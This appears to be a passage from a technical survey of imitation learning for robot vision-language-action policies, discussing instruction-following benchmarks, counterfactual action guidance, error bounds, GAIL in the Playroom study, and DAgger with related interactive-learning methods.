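In the repeat, APT had almost no advantage with new instructions and did worse with moved objects. The result for $\pi_{0.5}$ with new instructions differed most. Chen and colleagues got about 28% after correcting how the benchmark delivers instructions to the policy, which agrees with the repeat. The 1% result therefore probably came from a fault in the test, and it made both APT and LangForce look better by comparison.

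LangForce scored low when objects were moved. Xu and colleagues suggest that a stronger link between words and actions weakened the policy's use of vision. If so, a remedy for the scene shortcut can make the instruction shortcut worse.

### Strengthening the instruction while the robot runs

*Counterfactual action guidance*, which Fang and colleagues propose, leaves the trained policy unchanged. At each decision it computes one action with the instruction, $a_{\text{cond}}$, and one without it, $a_{\text{uncond}}$, and exaggerates the difference:

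$$a = a_{\text{uncond}} + \omega\,(a_{\text{cond}} - a_{\text{uncond}})$$

Setting $\omega = 1$ gives the ordinary policy. Suppose the arm would move 10 centimetres left, towards the old target, with no instruction, and 4 centimetres left with the new instruction. With $\omega = 1.5$ it moves 1 centimetre left, and with $\omega = 3$ it moves 8 centimetres right. If $\omega$ is too large, the arm overshoots, and Fang and colleagues found that strong guidance made movements less accurate.

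The action without an instruction can come from the same policy with the instruction left out, or from a separate policy trained only on images. For $\pi_{0.5}$ on LIBERO-CF, leaving out the instruction raised success from 13.2% to 16.8%, while using a separate policy raised it to 21.7%. Using a separate policy also reduced how often $\pi_{0.5}$ completed the old task, from 60.9% to 36.2%. For OpenVLA-OFT, success rose only from 0.4% to 2.1%. In tests on a real arm, guidance raised success by an average of 17.2 percentage points.

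The formula exaggerates any effect of the instruction, including a harmful one. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, $\pi_{0.5}$ reached a moved can of soup in 21 of 50 attempts without guidance and in only 5 with it. In most of the other attempts with guidance, the gripper closed on the butter, which was now where the soup had been. Success on the original LIBERO tasks also fell, from 96.7% to 87.7%.

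Zhang and colleagues therefore adjust the two routes separately. $\pi_{0.5}$ produces actions by refining random noise in small steps, and at each step the network predicts a direction of change, $v$. Blocking one route at a time shows how much of $v$ comes from the route through the image, $v_g$, and how much from the direct route, $v_d$. Their method uses

$$\tilde{v} = v + 5\,v_g - v_d$$

instead. On the suite where moved objects caused most trouble, success rose from 16.6% to 40.8%, while success on the original tasks fell only slightly, to 95.2%. The method needs no training, but it works only if the policy can locate the object. It did not help with a bottle of barbecue sauce, whose name had little effect on where the network directed its attention.

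### Counterfactual tasks remain hard

Even with guidance, the best result on LIBERO-CF is far below the 97% that the same policy achieves on the original tasks. Some of the gap is due to a lack of skill. With the stronger form of guidance, $\pi_{0.5}$ touched the named object in 46.3% of attempts but completed the task in only 21.7%. It had seen few or no demonstrations of these tasks in these scenes.

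A few demonstrations of alternative tasks can make a large difference. Fang and colleagues trained a real robot arm on 20 demonstrations of each main task and varied the number of demonstrations for four alternative tasks in the same scenes. Without any demonstrations of the alternatives, the arm succeeded in 3 of 40 trials. Two demonstrations of each alternative raised this to 22, and adding guidance raised it to 30.

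A policy can also fail to follow instructions when it has the necessary skills. Guo and colleagues designed RoboFollow to test only movements that the policy has already learned. Up to 16 tasks share each scene, which gives an entropy of 3.78 bits, so the policy has to use the instruction in training. $\pi_{0.5}$ completed 90% of the tasks under training conditions, but only 6% without an instruction and 23% when both the layout and the instruction changed. In that last test, its average score for choosing the right object, relation or order of steps fell from 92% to 36%, so most of the loss came from wrong choices rather than difficulty with the movement.

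Guo and colleagues also tried LangForce, a form of guidance, stronger vision-language models and additional training on questions about images. None of these closed the gap. Scenes with many possible tasks require a policy to use the instruction, but it can still do so by memorising a response to each of the 75 training tasks. To prevent this, the data must also pair the same words with different movements in different scenes.

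## How does a shift in observations differ from a shift in instructions?

A robot's actions affect what it sees next but not an instruction given at the start, so the errors caused by unfamiliar images and unfamiliar instructions can grow at different rates as tasks get longer.

### The probability of an episode

The probability of a whole episode is a product of three parts:

$$P(\ell, o_1, a_1, \dots, o_T, a_T) = \underbrace{p(\ell, o_1)}_{\text{start}}\;\underbrace{\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(a_t \mid o_{\le t}, \ell)}_{\text{policy}}\;\underbrace{\prod_{t=1}^{T-1}p(o_{t+1}\mid o_{\le t}, a_{\le t})}_{\text{world}}$$

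where $o_{\le t}$ means all the observations up to step $t$. Replacing the demonstrator with the learned policy changes only the middle part. The instruction $\ell$ and the first image come from the first part, so their distribution is the same whoever controls the arm. The image at step 100 depends on the 99 actions before it, so its distribution can be different.

An external shift changes one of the other two parts, as when new wording changes the first or a heavier mug changes the last. The policy can also create unfamiliar combinations of image and instruction. If someone says "put the mug in the sink" and the arm carries it to the shelf, both the sentence and the image of a mug near the shelf may be familiar, but no recording contains them together.

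### What a misread instruction can cost

The factorization leads to a simple bound on the cost of misreading. It is a derivation from simplified assumptions, not an experimental result. Suppose the policy misreads the instruction in a share $\delta$ of episodes and acts on the same wrong reading until the end. In all other episodes it acts exactly as the demonstrator would, so there is no excess cost. A misread episode can cost at most 1 more per step, or $T$ in total. The expected excess is therefore at most

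$$(1-\delta)\times 0 + \delta \times T = \delta T$$

If the policy also makes action errors at a rate of $\varepsilon$ per step when it reads correctly, the limit becomes $\delta T + \varepsilon T^2$.

With $\delta = 0.001$ and $T = 1{,}000$, misreadings add at most 1 to the total cost. Action errors at the same rate per step add about 368 in the example where any mistake breaks the mug. If the task is twice as long, at 2,000 steps, the limit for misreadings doubles to 2 and the total for action errors roughly triples to 1,136.

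A longer task gives the policy more chances to slip but no more chances to misread the instruction. A misreading is still not a milder error, since it can spoil an episode from the first step, while a slip spoils only what follows it. The two rates are also measured differently, with $\delta$ as the share of episodes that contain a misreading and $\varepsilon$ as the share of steps that contain a slip.

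A misread instruction can still lead the policy into unfamiliar scenes. An arm that blends two memorised motions may reach a position that neither motion passes through, which makes further errors more likely. The bound of $\delta T$ already covers these errors because it counts every step of a misread episode as an error.

The assumption that a VLA's reading of the instruction stays the same is less secure, because the model processes the instruction again, together with the latest image, each time it chooses actions. If it had a new chance $\delta$ of misreading the instruction at every step, misreadings would behave like action errors and could add as much as $\delta T^2$ to the total loss.

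There is some evidence that a policy's reading of an instruction depends on the image. *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Yin and Zhang, 2026) tested policies on ten tasks that share one scene. One of these policies, VLA-Adapter, has a branch that processes the instruction together with the image, and a separate path for vision. Giving the instruction branch the same dummy image throughout raised success with reworded instructions from 46.8% to 61.6%.

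They also compared a policy's actions under a reworded instruction with its actions under the usual wording of each of the ten tasks. If the policy's interpretation of the instruction was fixed at the start, its success rate with new wording should be roughly its usual success rate multiplied by how often its actions most closely matched those for the correct task.

| Policy | Success, usual wording | Closest match is the correct task | Product | Success, new wording |
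|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 93.0% | 94.1% | 88% | 73.6% |
| VLA-Adapter | 98.2% | 67.5% | 66% | 46.8% |
| SmolVLA | 72.0% | 51.6% | 37% | 4.5% |

Actual success was lower than the product in all three cases. This is only a rough check, but it suggests that new wording also causes errors during the episode, either by changing how the policy interprets the instruction or by making each action slightly less accurate. Such errors belong in the $\varepsilon T^2$ term.

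### Moved cameras and changed starting positions

Shifts in observations can also be external, as when someone moves the camera. The resulting errors can then add policy-induced shift.

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) altered the LIBERO tasks in seven ways, one at a time. Among other changes, the team moved the camera up to twice as far away or swung it around the scene, changed the arm's starting joint angles, and had a language model reword the instructions, in one case describing a plate as a flat surface used for holding food. They then removed the tasks that most policies solved, which left 10,030.

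The table gives success rates for policies trained only on the ordinary LIBERO tasks. The last two rows come from *StellaVLA* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

| Policy | Original tasks | Camera moved | Robot start changed | Instruction reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 56.4% | 31.9% | 79.5% |
| $\pi_0$ | 94.2% | 13.8% | 6.0% | 58.8% |
| StarVLA-OFT | 96.6% | 47.0% | 60.1% | 87.0% |
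| StellaVLA | 98.8% | 70.5% | 74.8% | 95.3% |

The newer scores may cover a slightly different set of tasks. Xu and colleagues compare them with figures from before the easiest tasks were removed, when OpenVLA-OFT scored 59.7%, 37.2% and 81.5%. StellaVLA also receives a demonstration of the task in text and images, while StarVLA-OFT, which uses the same underlying model, does not. On the original tasks, StellaVLA's success rate fell to 62.4% without the demonstration and to 44.9% with one for the wrong task. Its 95.3% with reworded instructions may therefore depend heavily on the demonstration.

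Rewording generally did the least harm to the four policies, but $\pi_0$-FAST, a variant of $\pi_0$, succeeded less often with reworded instructions (61.0% of attempts) than with a moved camera (65.1%). The ranking also depends partly on how large the researchers made each change, because there is no common scale for comparing a camera swung by 45 degrees with a plate described in an odd way.

When researchers change the robot's starting position, the shift is external, but the policy faces an arm slightly out of place, much as it would after an error of its own. OpenVLA-OFT's 31.9% success rate under this change suggests that it would also recover poorly from drift caused by its own errors.

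Fei and colleagues then trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 additional recordings, made by replaying the original actions in altered scenes and keeping the successful attempts. Success with moved cameras rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, although the new training viewpoints were only about 5 degrees from those in the test. Success with changed starting positions rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. The new recordings included no changed starting positions. Replay would not easily produce them, because an arm that starts elsewhere needs different actions, whereas the original actions still work when only the camera has moved.

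*Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap between the two kinds of shift. Its best method succeeded more than 91% of the time when instructions were rephrased or objects were described differently. With a new viewpoint and background, that method succeeded 45% of the time, and every other method scored at least 17 points lower.

### When rewording seems harmless

When the scene alone identifies the task, a policy can also score well on reworded instructions by ignoring them.

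In *Colosseum V2*, Morgan, Oh and colleagues (2026) trained $\pi_{0.5}$ and ACT, a much smaller chunking policy, on 28 simulated tasks for one or two arms. When they paraphrased the instructions, ACT's success fell by 0.28 on one-arm tasks and 0.57 on two-arm tasks, while $\pi_{0.5}$'s fell by 19.16 and 24.0.

Morgan and colleagues call these figures percent changes, but the chart's caption describes them as changes in the raw success rate, averaged over tasks that started with at least 10% success, so they are most likely percentage points. The study also reports a 63.6% drop for $\pi_{0.5}$ on two-arm tasks, which is relative to its original success rate and covers all of those tasks. $\pi_{0.5}$ originally succeeded in only 12.6% of attempts across all two-arm tasks, so the average drop of 24 points can only apply to the smaller set that started with at least 10% success.

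ACT was also almost unaffected when the instruction was missing, consisted of random words, or belonged to a different task. Morgan and colleagues suggest that ACT ignores language. The result with another task's instruction strongly supports this, since a policy that followed that instruction would have stopped doing the original task. In that test, $\pi_{0.5}$ lost 87.8% of its success on two-arm tasks, as a policy that follows instructions should.

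Altered images, unlike paraphrased instructions, harmed ACT more than $\pi_{0.5}$. Changes in colour, texture, lighting and viewpoint lowered ACT's success by about 29% on average, but $\pi_{0.5}$'s by only 8% to 10%. Paraphrasing therefore harmed $\pi_{0.5}$ more than the average visual change did, contrary to the usual pattern on LIBERO-Plus.

OpenVLA-OFT did well with reworded instructions on LIBERO-Plus for a similar reason to ACT. It almost never succeeded there, as on LIBERO-CF, when the instruction named a different object in the same scene. Fei and colleagues also found that removing the instruction hardly changed its success rate in the suite where the robot picks up groceries.

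A policy can also be sensitive to an instruction's wording without following it. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) replaced instructions in that grocery suite with random sentences, which lowered the success rate of $\pi_{0.5}$ from 98.2% to 64.9%. But when the instruction named another object within reach, the arm still went for the original object in 86.5% of attempts and for the new one in 13.0%. Three other policies went for the original object even more often. A simple classifier could identify the newly named object from the policies' internal features, so the information was present but rarely determined which object the arm picked up.

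### What a sound test needs

A test of language should therefore vary both the wording and the goal.

| Policy | Same goal, new wording | New goal, same scene |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the instruction | Does the original task | Does the original task |
| Recognises only the training sentences | Often fails | Does the new task if the sentence is familiar |
| Follows the meaning | Does the original task | Does the new task |

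Testing only paraphrases cannot separate the first policy from the third, and testing only new goals in familiar wording cannot separate the second from the third. The new goal must also be one the policy has the skill to achieve. Jiang and colleagues recorded both which object the arm approached and whether it finished the task, which helps to distinguish choosing the wrong object from grasping clumsily.

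The trials should also come in pairs that differ only in the instruction, with the same starting scene and random numbers. Suppose successes fall from 80 to 75 across 100 pairs. If five pairs went from success to failure and none went the other way, chance alone would produce this only once in 32 times. If 25 pairs went from success to failure and 20 went the other way, the net loss is the same but could easily be chance.

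Yin and Zhang's experiment comes close to this standard. It uses paired comparisons on LIBERO-Para, a set of 4,092 trials with reworded instructions. All ten tasks share a scene, so a policy cannot succeed consistently without using the instruction. When a modified version of $\pi_{0.5}$ received instructions for the wrong task, its success fell from 75.6% to 2.9%. The ordinary $\pi_{0.5}$'s drop from 93.0% to 73.6% is therefore a fair measure of how much new wording harms a policy that uses language. OpenVLA-OFT dropped from 97.9% to 64.7%, a larger loss than on LIBERO-Plus, where the scene often identifies the task.

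Harsher changes to the instruction can be as damaging as changes to the image. In *LIBERO-MOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested seven VLAs on paired trials. On average, the VLAs kept 55.4% of their ordinary success with altered images and 56.4% with altered instructions. Some failures with altered instructions were reasonable, because one of the changes made the instruction ambiguous.

OpenVLA-OFT kept about two-thirds of its success under most of these language changes but only 0.4% when the instruction contained distracting content. A policy that mostly ignores which object an instruction names could still fail this way if unfamiliar text disrupts its movements without directing them, as random sentences did in Jiang and colleagues' experiment.

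Some newer benchmarks include these controls. *HandsOn* (Luo, He and colleagues, 2026) provides 32 paraphrases of each goal for training and holds out eight more for testing. The paper also reports that two VLAs hardly responded to which object the instruction named.

### When instructions respond to the policy

In ordinary use, people react to what a robot does. If the arm reaches for the wrong mug, someone may say "no, the other one", a sentence that won't appear in recordings where nobody made that mistake. The probability of the episode then includes a factor for each new instruction, and that factor depends on the robot's earlier actions, so the shift in language becomes policy-induced.

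If an episode contains $K$ instructions and the policy misreads each with probability $\delta$, the chance of at least one misreading is at most $K\delta$, and the expected excess cost is at most $K\delta T$. With a new instruction at every step, $K = T$ and the bound becomes $\delta T^2$, the same form as the bound for action errors.

Some policies, such as those Wu and colleagues studied, write a short plan, act on it, and update it as the scene changes, so a mistake can affect the next plan. In tests on familiar tasks, the plans were always correct and most failures came from the actions. In an unfamiliar scene, the plan could still be wrong, and the policy would then follow an instruction that no person gave.

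### The Playroom study

*Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues, 2020), an early large study from DeepMind, trained a system to give instructions as well as follow them. People played in pairs in the Playroom, a simulated set of rooms with randomly arranged toys and furniture. One player, the *setter*, received a prompt such as "Ask the other player to lift something", looked around, and typed an instruction or question that suited the room. The other, the *solver*, had to carry it out or answer it. Each episode lasted up to two minutes.

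Abramson and colleagues collected 610,608 episodes, about two years of interaction, with 320,144 different setter messages. Because setters made up their own requests in randomly arranged rooms, the task was seldom clear from the scene alone. The researchers then trained a single network to play both setter and solver.

A solver trained only by cloning succeeded in 20.1% of episodes, as judged by people who watched recordings. Human solvers succeeded in over 90%. The first improvement was to also train the network to tell whether an instruction and a video came from the same episode, and to identify which coloured objects were in view. These two tasks taught it to connect words with images and raised success to 37.3%, but the solver still learned only from situations that people had reached.

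### Adversarial imitation

To train the solver in situations that it reached itself, the researchers used *generative adversarial imitation learning* (GAIL), a method that Ho and Ermon proposed in 2016. It trains a second network, the *discriminator*, to tell human behaviour from the policy's. Let $D(s)$ be the probability that the discriminator assigns to $s$ being human, where $s$ is a situation or a short sequence of observations. Training the discriminator means minimising

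$$-\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d(\pi^E)}\big[\ln D(s)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d(\hat{\pi})}\big[\ln(1-D(s))\big]$$

For a fixed policy, the best possible discriminator is

$$D(s)=\frac{d^E(s)}{d^E(s)+\hat{d}(s)}$$

where $d^E(s)$ and $\hat{d}(s)$ are how often $s$ occurs with the human and with the policy in control. The policy then practises by reinforcement learning, with $-\ln(1-D(s))$ as its reward.

If a situation is four times as common in human episodes as in the policy's, $D$ is 0.8 and the reward is 1.61. If it is a quarter as common, $D$ is 0.2 and the reward is 0.22. A policy that has drifted into situations that are rare in human episodes therefore earns more reward by returning to common ones, which cloning does not train it to do. As the policy improves, the discriminator has to learn finer differences, so the reward keeps changing. In theory, the process settles when the two distributions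 match.

GAIL needs no further human demonstrations, but it needs an environment to practise in and a reasonable starting policy. In a simpler test, where the task was to put a named object on a bed, GAIL without cloning learned nothing useful, so the Playroom solver used both. Cloning taught it which actions people take, and GAIL rewarded it for reaching human-like situations. GAIL's discriminator received the images and the instruction but not the actions.

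### Impossible instructions and setter replay

Practice also required instructions, and no person could stay to give them, so the network itself acted as the setter. Early in training, it often generated instructions that were impossible to carry out in the room it was in, and the solver learned nothing from these episodes. The first factor in the probability of an episode, $p(\ell, o_1)$, now depended on the network being trained.

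The remedy was *setter replay*. Half of the practice episodes recreated a room from the human recordings and replayed the human setter's actions and words step by step, while the solver acted freely. The instructions in those episodes again had the same distribution as in the recordings.

The table's middle column gives the solver's success with recorded human instructions. The last column gives the share of episodes in which both sides succeeded when the network played both roles.

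| Training | Solver succeeds | Setter and solver both succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning alone | 20.1% | 10.4% |
| With word-image tasks | 37.3% | 23.6% |
| With GAIL as well | 46.8% | 33.9% |
| With setter replay as well | 57.0% | 39.6% |

Replay added about 10 points to the solver's success, as much as GAIL did, so the quality of the instructions mattered about as much as the chance to practise. This gain did not come from a better setter, because when the setter mentioned a coloured object, that object was in the room about 69% of the time with or without replay, compared with 24% for cloning alone and 87% for people. The largest gain came from the word-image tasks, which involved no practice.

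The test could have favoured the last version because, like setter replay, it used recorded human instructions. However, the same solver succeeded in 59.0% of episodes with live human setters, so its advantage was not limited to recordings. The versions trained with GAIL were worse than the others at predicting human actions in held-out episodes, so validation loss again ranked the policies in the wrong order.

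A replayed setter cannot answer a question or correct a mistake, so the method suits only tasks where the instruction can stay fixed. Abramson and colleagues also consider it impractical for real robots, because someone would have to restore the room to how it was at the start of each recording.

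## What does asking the expert during training buy?

GAIL lets a policy practise, but nobody tells it the right action in a new situation. In *DAgger* (dataset aggregation), the expert supplies that action. Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger in 2011 so that total error would grow in proportion to a task's length instead of its square.

### The DAgger loop

Training starts with ordinary demonstrations and a policy cloned from them. DAgger then repeats four steps:

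1. The current policy attempts the task, and the computer records the situations it reaches.
2. The expert labels each situation with the action they would have taken there.
3. The developers add these labelled situations to the dataset, which keeps everything from earlier rounds.
4. They train a new policy on the whole dataset.

After $N$ rounds, they keep the policy that does best in validation.

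The robot carries out the policy's actions, not the expert's. If the gripper tips the mug over, the next images show a mug on its side, and the expert labels those images too. As Santana describes it, the expert decides whether they agree with the policy's action and, if not, what the policy should have done.

Early policies can be so poor that they spend most of an attempt in situations no competent policy would reach. The expert may therefore share control at first. In round $i$, the expert chooses each action with probability $\beta_i$, so the robot follows the mixture

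$$\pi_i = \beta_i\,\pi^E + (1-\beta_i)\,\hat{\pi}_i$$

With $\beta_1 = 1$, the first round consists of plain demonstrations. If $\beta$ then halves each round, the expert chooses half the actions in round two and a quarter in round three. The average of the $\beta_i$ has to approach zero, because otherwise the data come from the expert and learner acting together, whereas the learner will act alone in use. Ross and colleagues found that the simplest version, in which the expert controls only the first round, often worked best.

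### No-regret learning

The argument for retraining on all the data comes from *online learning*, the study of repeated decisions under changing conditions. In each round, a player picks a policy and then learns its loss. The loss function $\ell_i$ may change from round to round in any way. The player's average *regret* $\gamma_N$ is the difference between their average loss and $\varepsilon_N$, the average loss of the best single policy, chosen with hindsight:

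$$\gamma_N = \frac{\ell_1(\hat{\pi}_1)+\dots+\ell_N(\hat{\pi}_N)}{N} - \varepsilon_N, \qquad \varepsilon_N = \min_{\pi\in\Pi}\frac{\ell_1(\pi)+\dots+\ell_N(\pi)}{N}$$

If the player averaged a loss of 0.05 and the best fixed policy would have averaged 0.03, the regret is 0.02. A method is *no-regret* if $\gamma_N$ approaches zero as $N$ grows.

In DAgger, $\ell_i(\pi)$ is the rate at which $\pi$ disagrees with the expert in the situations that round $i$'s policy reached (ignoring the mixing). So $\ell_i(\hat{\pi}_i)$ is that policy's error in its own situations, which cloning cannot measure. The other term, $\varepsilon_N$, is the error of the policy that best fits all the collected data. The $N$ policies therefore have an average error of $\varepsilon_N + \gamma_N$ in their own situations, so DAgger has found at least one policy whose error is at most this average.

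This avoids the circular problem of needing a policy to collect the data that will train it. The guarantee covers the sequence of policies as a whole, so no policy has to train on the situations it leads to itself.

Retraining on everything collected so far picks the policy that would have done best on that data. This has no regret if the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards in every direction, as it does for a regularised linear model. The number of rounds needed then grows roughly in proportion to $T$. A deep network's loss isn't convex in its parameters, so the guarantee doesn't directly apply. Osa and colleagues point out that any other no-regret method, such as gradient descent on each new batch, can replace full retraining.

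### What one wrong action costs

How much those errors cost depends on the *recoverability* $\mu$, the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert acts from then on. If $\hat{\varepsilon}$ is the learned policy's error rate in its own situations, Ross and colleagues prove that

$$J(\hat{\pi}) \le J(\pi^E) + \mu T\hat{\varepsilon}$$

The proof uses a handover, like Rajaraman and colleagues' proof for cloning, but here the learned policy controls the arm first and the expert finishes the task. Moving the handover past step $t$ changes only who acts at that step. The learned policy has reached this situation by itself, so its action differs from the expert's with probability $\hat{\varepsilon}_t$. The expert acts afterwards, so a difference adds at most $\mu$. Moving the handover from the start of the task to the end therefore adds at most $\mu(\hat{\varepsilon}_1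 + \dots + \hat{\varepsilon}_T) = \mu T\hat{\varepsilon}$.

In Janson's three-state example, a wrong first action leads to a bad state, and the cloned policy stays there because no demonstration shows how to leave. Suppose the expert could leave in one step, so that $\mu = 1$. DAgger's policy eventually enters the bad state during training, the expert labels that state with the action that leaves it, and the next policy learns to leave. With $T = 100$ and the same 10% chance of a wrong first action, the expected loss falls from 9.9 to 0.1.

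For the mug that breaks, $\mu$ is close to $T$, because even the expert cannot put it back together. Until it breaks, the demonstrations already cover the arm's situations, and afterwards no label helps. At an error rate of 0.001 while the mug is intact, the expected cost over 1,000 steps is 368 with or without DAgger. More generally, *Of Moments and Matching* (2021) proves that when $\mu$ grows in proportion to $T$, the loss can grow with $T^2$ even if the learner can query the expert, and that keeping the loss linear in $T$ requires an error rate that shrinks as the task gets longer.

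With continuous actions, almost every action is slightly wrong, so a limit on the cost of any wrong action is less useful. *Agnostic Interactive Imitation Learning* (2023) allows $\mu$ to instead limit the extra cost per unit of distance from the expert's action.

### Karts and obstacles

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game like the one in Bagnell's example, where more laps by the same driver did not help cloning. They used a linear steering model and a human expert, and each round added one lap, or about 1,000 labelled images. After five rounds the policy almost never fell off the track, and after 15 it never did.

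In a Super Mario game, the expert was a planning program that could read the game's internal state and simulate the future. It always jumped well before an obstacle, so its demonstrations never showed Mario standing right against one, and the cloned policy often got stuck there. DAgger's policies got stuck too, but the planner then labelled those situations, and later policies learned to get free. How much the expert acted during training made little difference to the average distance covered per stage, which was 3,030 when $\beta$ was halved each round and 2,980 when the expert acted only in the first round, out of a possible 4,200 to 4,300.

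### A limit that queries cannot beat

Both learners were linear models, which probably could not reproduce their experts exactly. DAgger's advantage is harder to find when the policy class contains the expert. For a deterministic expert, Foster and colleagues bound DAgger's excess loss by about $\mu T\ln|\Pi|/n$, where $n$ is the number of attempts that the expert labels in full. Log-loss cloning achieves about $R\ln|\Pi|/n$, where the total reward $R$ is at most $T$ if each step is worth at most one point. With shared parameters, DAgger's guarantee is therefore better only if $\mu$ is well below 1.

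A better proof would not change this, because Foster and colleagues construct tasks with two states, two actions, two candidate policies and $\mu = 1$ in which every method, with or without expert queries, loses at least a constant times $T/n$.

Suppose, for example, that one attempt in 1,000 happens with the kitchen lights off, and the robot doesn't know which of two actions is right in the dark. After 1,000 labelled attempts, there is a 37% chance that none was in the dark, in which case the robot has to guess. A wrong guess loses one point at every step, while an expert who took over would lose only one point in total. Queries don't help, because the robot can't put itself in the dark to ask. For a 1,000-step task, the expected loss is about 0.18 points.

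DAgger does have an advantage if every step has its own parameters, because its guarantee then replaces $R$ in the cloning bound with $\mu$, which can remove a factor of $T$. Few practical systems are built that way, so Foster and colleagues consider the result for shared parameters more important.

### Where interaction can still help

Foster and colleagues' lower bound covers the worst case over all policy classes. For particular classes, asking the expert during training can remove the need for almost all the data. They construct three examples of this, which they call somewhat contrived.

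One example is a two-step task where the expert's first action follows a complicated random pattern, but the right second action is easy to learn. An offline learner has to copy the pattern, because the demonstrations may not show how to continue after a different first action. DAgger doesn't have to copy it, because it can learn to correct the result at the second step. In another example, the expert reports how good each action would be, not only which one it prefers. This helps a learner that can ask the expert about situations the learner itself reaches, but adding the same information to the demonstrations doesn't help. The last example contains a situation that the expert never enters but where its answer would reveal its whole policy. DAgger doesn't look for such situations, so it gains nothing, while a learner that goes there on purpose needs only a few attempts.

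*When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin et al., 2026) develops the idea that asking the expert reduces what the learner has to represent. Its algorithm, OVI, needs a model of the expert's *value function*, which gives the reward to expect after each action if the expert then takes over. This function can be far simpler than the expert's policy, since an expert may choose among equally good actions in a complicated way. OVI trains a policy for each time step in turn. It collects situations reached by its policies for the earlier steps and asks the expert what to do in them. It then repeatedly finds the value function under which the expert's actions most outscore its own, and shifts its policy towards the actions that score highly under that function.

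Viano and colleagues prove that without querying the expert, a learner may need many demonstrations even when there are few candidate value functions. In one family of two-step tasks, there are only two candidates, but any offline method needs a number of demonstrations proportional to the number of states.

They also trained networks of different sizes on four simple control tasks, with experts that had 64 units per layer. Cloning and DAgger both did well when the learner also had 64 units per layer, but got worse as its network shrank. A simplified version of OVI still did well with two units per layer. So in these tasks, asking the expert for actions did not make up for a small network. However, the number of queries the theoretical guarantee allows for grows at least as fast as $T^5$.

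### Counting labels instead of attempts

Foster and colleagues count whole attempts, so an attempt with 500 labels counts the same as one with a single label. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, count the labels. Their algorithm, STAGGER, runs the current policy for a whole attempt, picks one situation from it at random, asks the expert what to do there, and immediately updates the policy. The version they analyse keeps a weight for every candidate policy and lowers the weights of those that gave the expert's answer a low probability. After training, it picks a policy at random from all the rounds for each new attempt.

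With a deterministic expert in the policy class and $m$ labels, the excess loss is at most about

$$\frac{\mu T\ln|\Pi|}{m}$$

In the earlier example with $T = R = 500$ and $\ln|\Pi| = 10$, cloning needed 10,000 demonstrations, or five million recorded steps, to lower its bound to 0.5 points. If $\mu = 1$, STAGGER reaches the same bound with 10,000 labels (again ignoring constants).

This doesn't contradict the lower bound, because the robot still has to make 10,000 attempts, but the expert labels only one situation per attempt instead of 500. Cloning's bound has to cover the case where one mistake ruins the whole run, so the learner has to check whether a candidate ever disagrees with the expert. If each mistake lowers the score by at most one point, only the average rate of disagreement matters, and labeling one random situation per attempt is enough to estimate it.

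A person may find it harder to judge an isolated situation than to record one more step of a demonstration. If a query takes $C$ times as much effort as a recorded step, STAGGER's guarantee is better as long as $C$ is well below $R/\mu$. In the example, $R/\mu$ is 500 if $\mu = 1$, but only 1 if a mistake can ruin the whole task. The analysis does not count the effort of running the robot's attempts, which is more reasonable for a simulator than for a physical robot.

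Li and Zhang compared the two methods on four simulated bodies in tasks of 1,000 steps. When a query counted the same as a recorded step, STAGGER often needed far fewer labels than cloning to come close to the expert's performance. On several tasks, with half as many labels, it did at least as well as cloning. The gains were smaller for Hopper and the four-legged Ant. The theory covers only discrete actions, and these tasks have continuous ones, so the experiments are stronger evidence for the method than for the theorem.

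### Demonstrations first, questions later

STAGGER starts without demonstrations, which wastes early attempts. A hybrid version, WARM-STAGGER, first discards every policy that disagrees with a set of demonstrations, then queries the expert. Li and Zhang prove that WARM-STAGGER is never much worse than the better of using demonstrations alone or queries alone, and give an example where it is much better than both.

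In this example, an expert drives along the edge of a cliff. The car occasionally slips onto a safe slope, and the expert steers it back. A wrong action on the edge sends the car off the cliff, while one on the slope takes it to a rest area, which the expert never enters but would know how to leave. Cloning never learns the way out of the rest area, so it needs demonstrations of almost the whole slope. STAGGER on its own keeps driving off the cliff before it has learned much about the edge. The hybrid learns the edge from a few demonstrations and the way out of the rest area from a few questions to the expert.

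In a simulation with 200 situations on the edge and 1,000 on the slope, starting with 800 recorded steps (eight demonstrations' worth) and then querying the expert was much more efficient than using either source alone. With only 200 recorded steps, the hybrid still had to explore the edge first. On the four simulated bodies, the hybrid beat both other methods when each query counted as two recorded steps against the budget, provided a suitable share of that budget went to demonstrations.

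### Cloning, a simulator or the expert

Spencer and colleagues offer a way to decide when questions are worth the trouble. They divide imitation problems into three regimes, assuming unlimited data.

| Regime | Policy class contains the expert | Expert visits the learner's situations | What is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Yes | Not required | Demonstrations |
| "Goldilocks" | No | Yes, at least occasionally | Demonstrations and a simulator |
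| Hard | No | No | Asking the expert |

In the Goldilocks regime, the policy class cannot match the expert everywhere, so it matters where the errors fall. ALICE runs the learned policy in a simulator to estimate how often it reaches each situation, and gives more weight to recordings of situations that the policy reaches more often than the expert did. If the policy meets fallen mugs four times as often as the demonstrator did, each recording of a fallen mug counts four times. The excess cost is then at most $\mu T(\varepsilon+\gamma)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the error on the reweighted recordings and $\gamma$ is the error in the estimated weights. For plain cloning the limit is $\mu CT\varepsilon$, where $C$ is the largest ratio of how often the policy reaches a situation to how often the expert did. If no recording shows a fallen mug, reweighting cannot help, and someone has to provide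 the correct action for that situation.

Spencer and colleagues found the standard benchmarks too easy for cloning, so these benchmarks could not show a benefit from ALICE. On Walker2d, for example, cloning scored 5,349 with 25 demonstrations, and the expert scored 5,496. The evidence for the effect of the policy class is better. *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations* (Laskey, Chuck and colleagues, 2016) compared cloning with DAgger on 100 random grid worlds. DAgger did better when the policy was a linear classifier, but the difference was negligible when the policy was a deep decision tree that could represent the expert.

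Even an "easy" problem can require many demonstrations. In the cliff example, the policy class contains the expert, so unlimited demonstrations would be enough, but a few questions to the expert replace a great many of them.

### When the expert's answers are wrong

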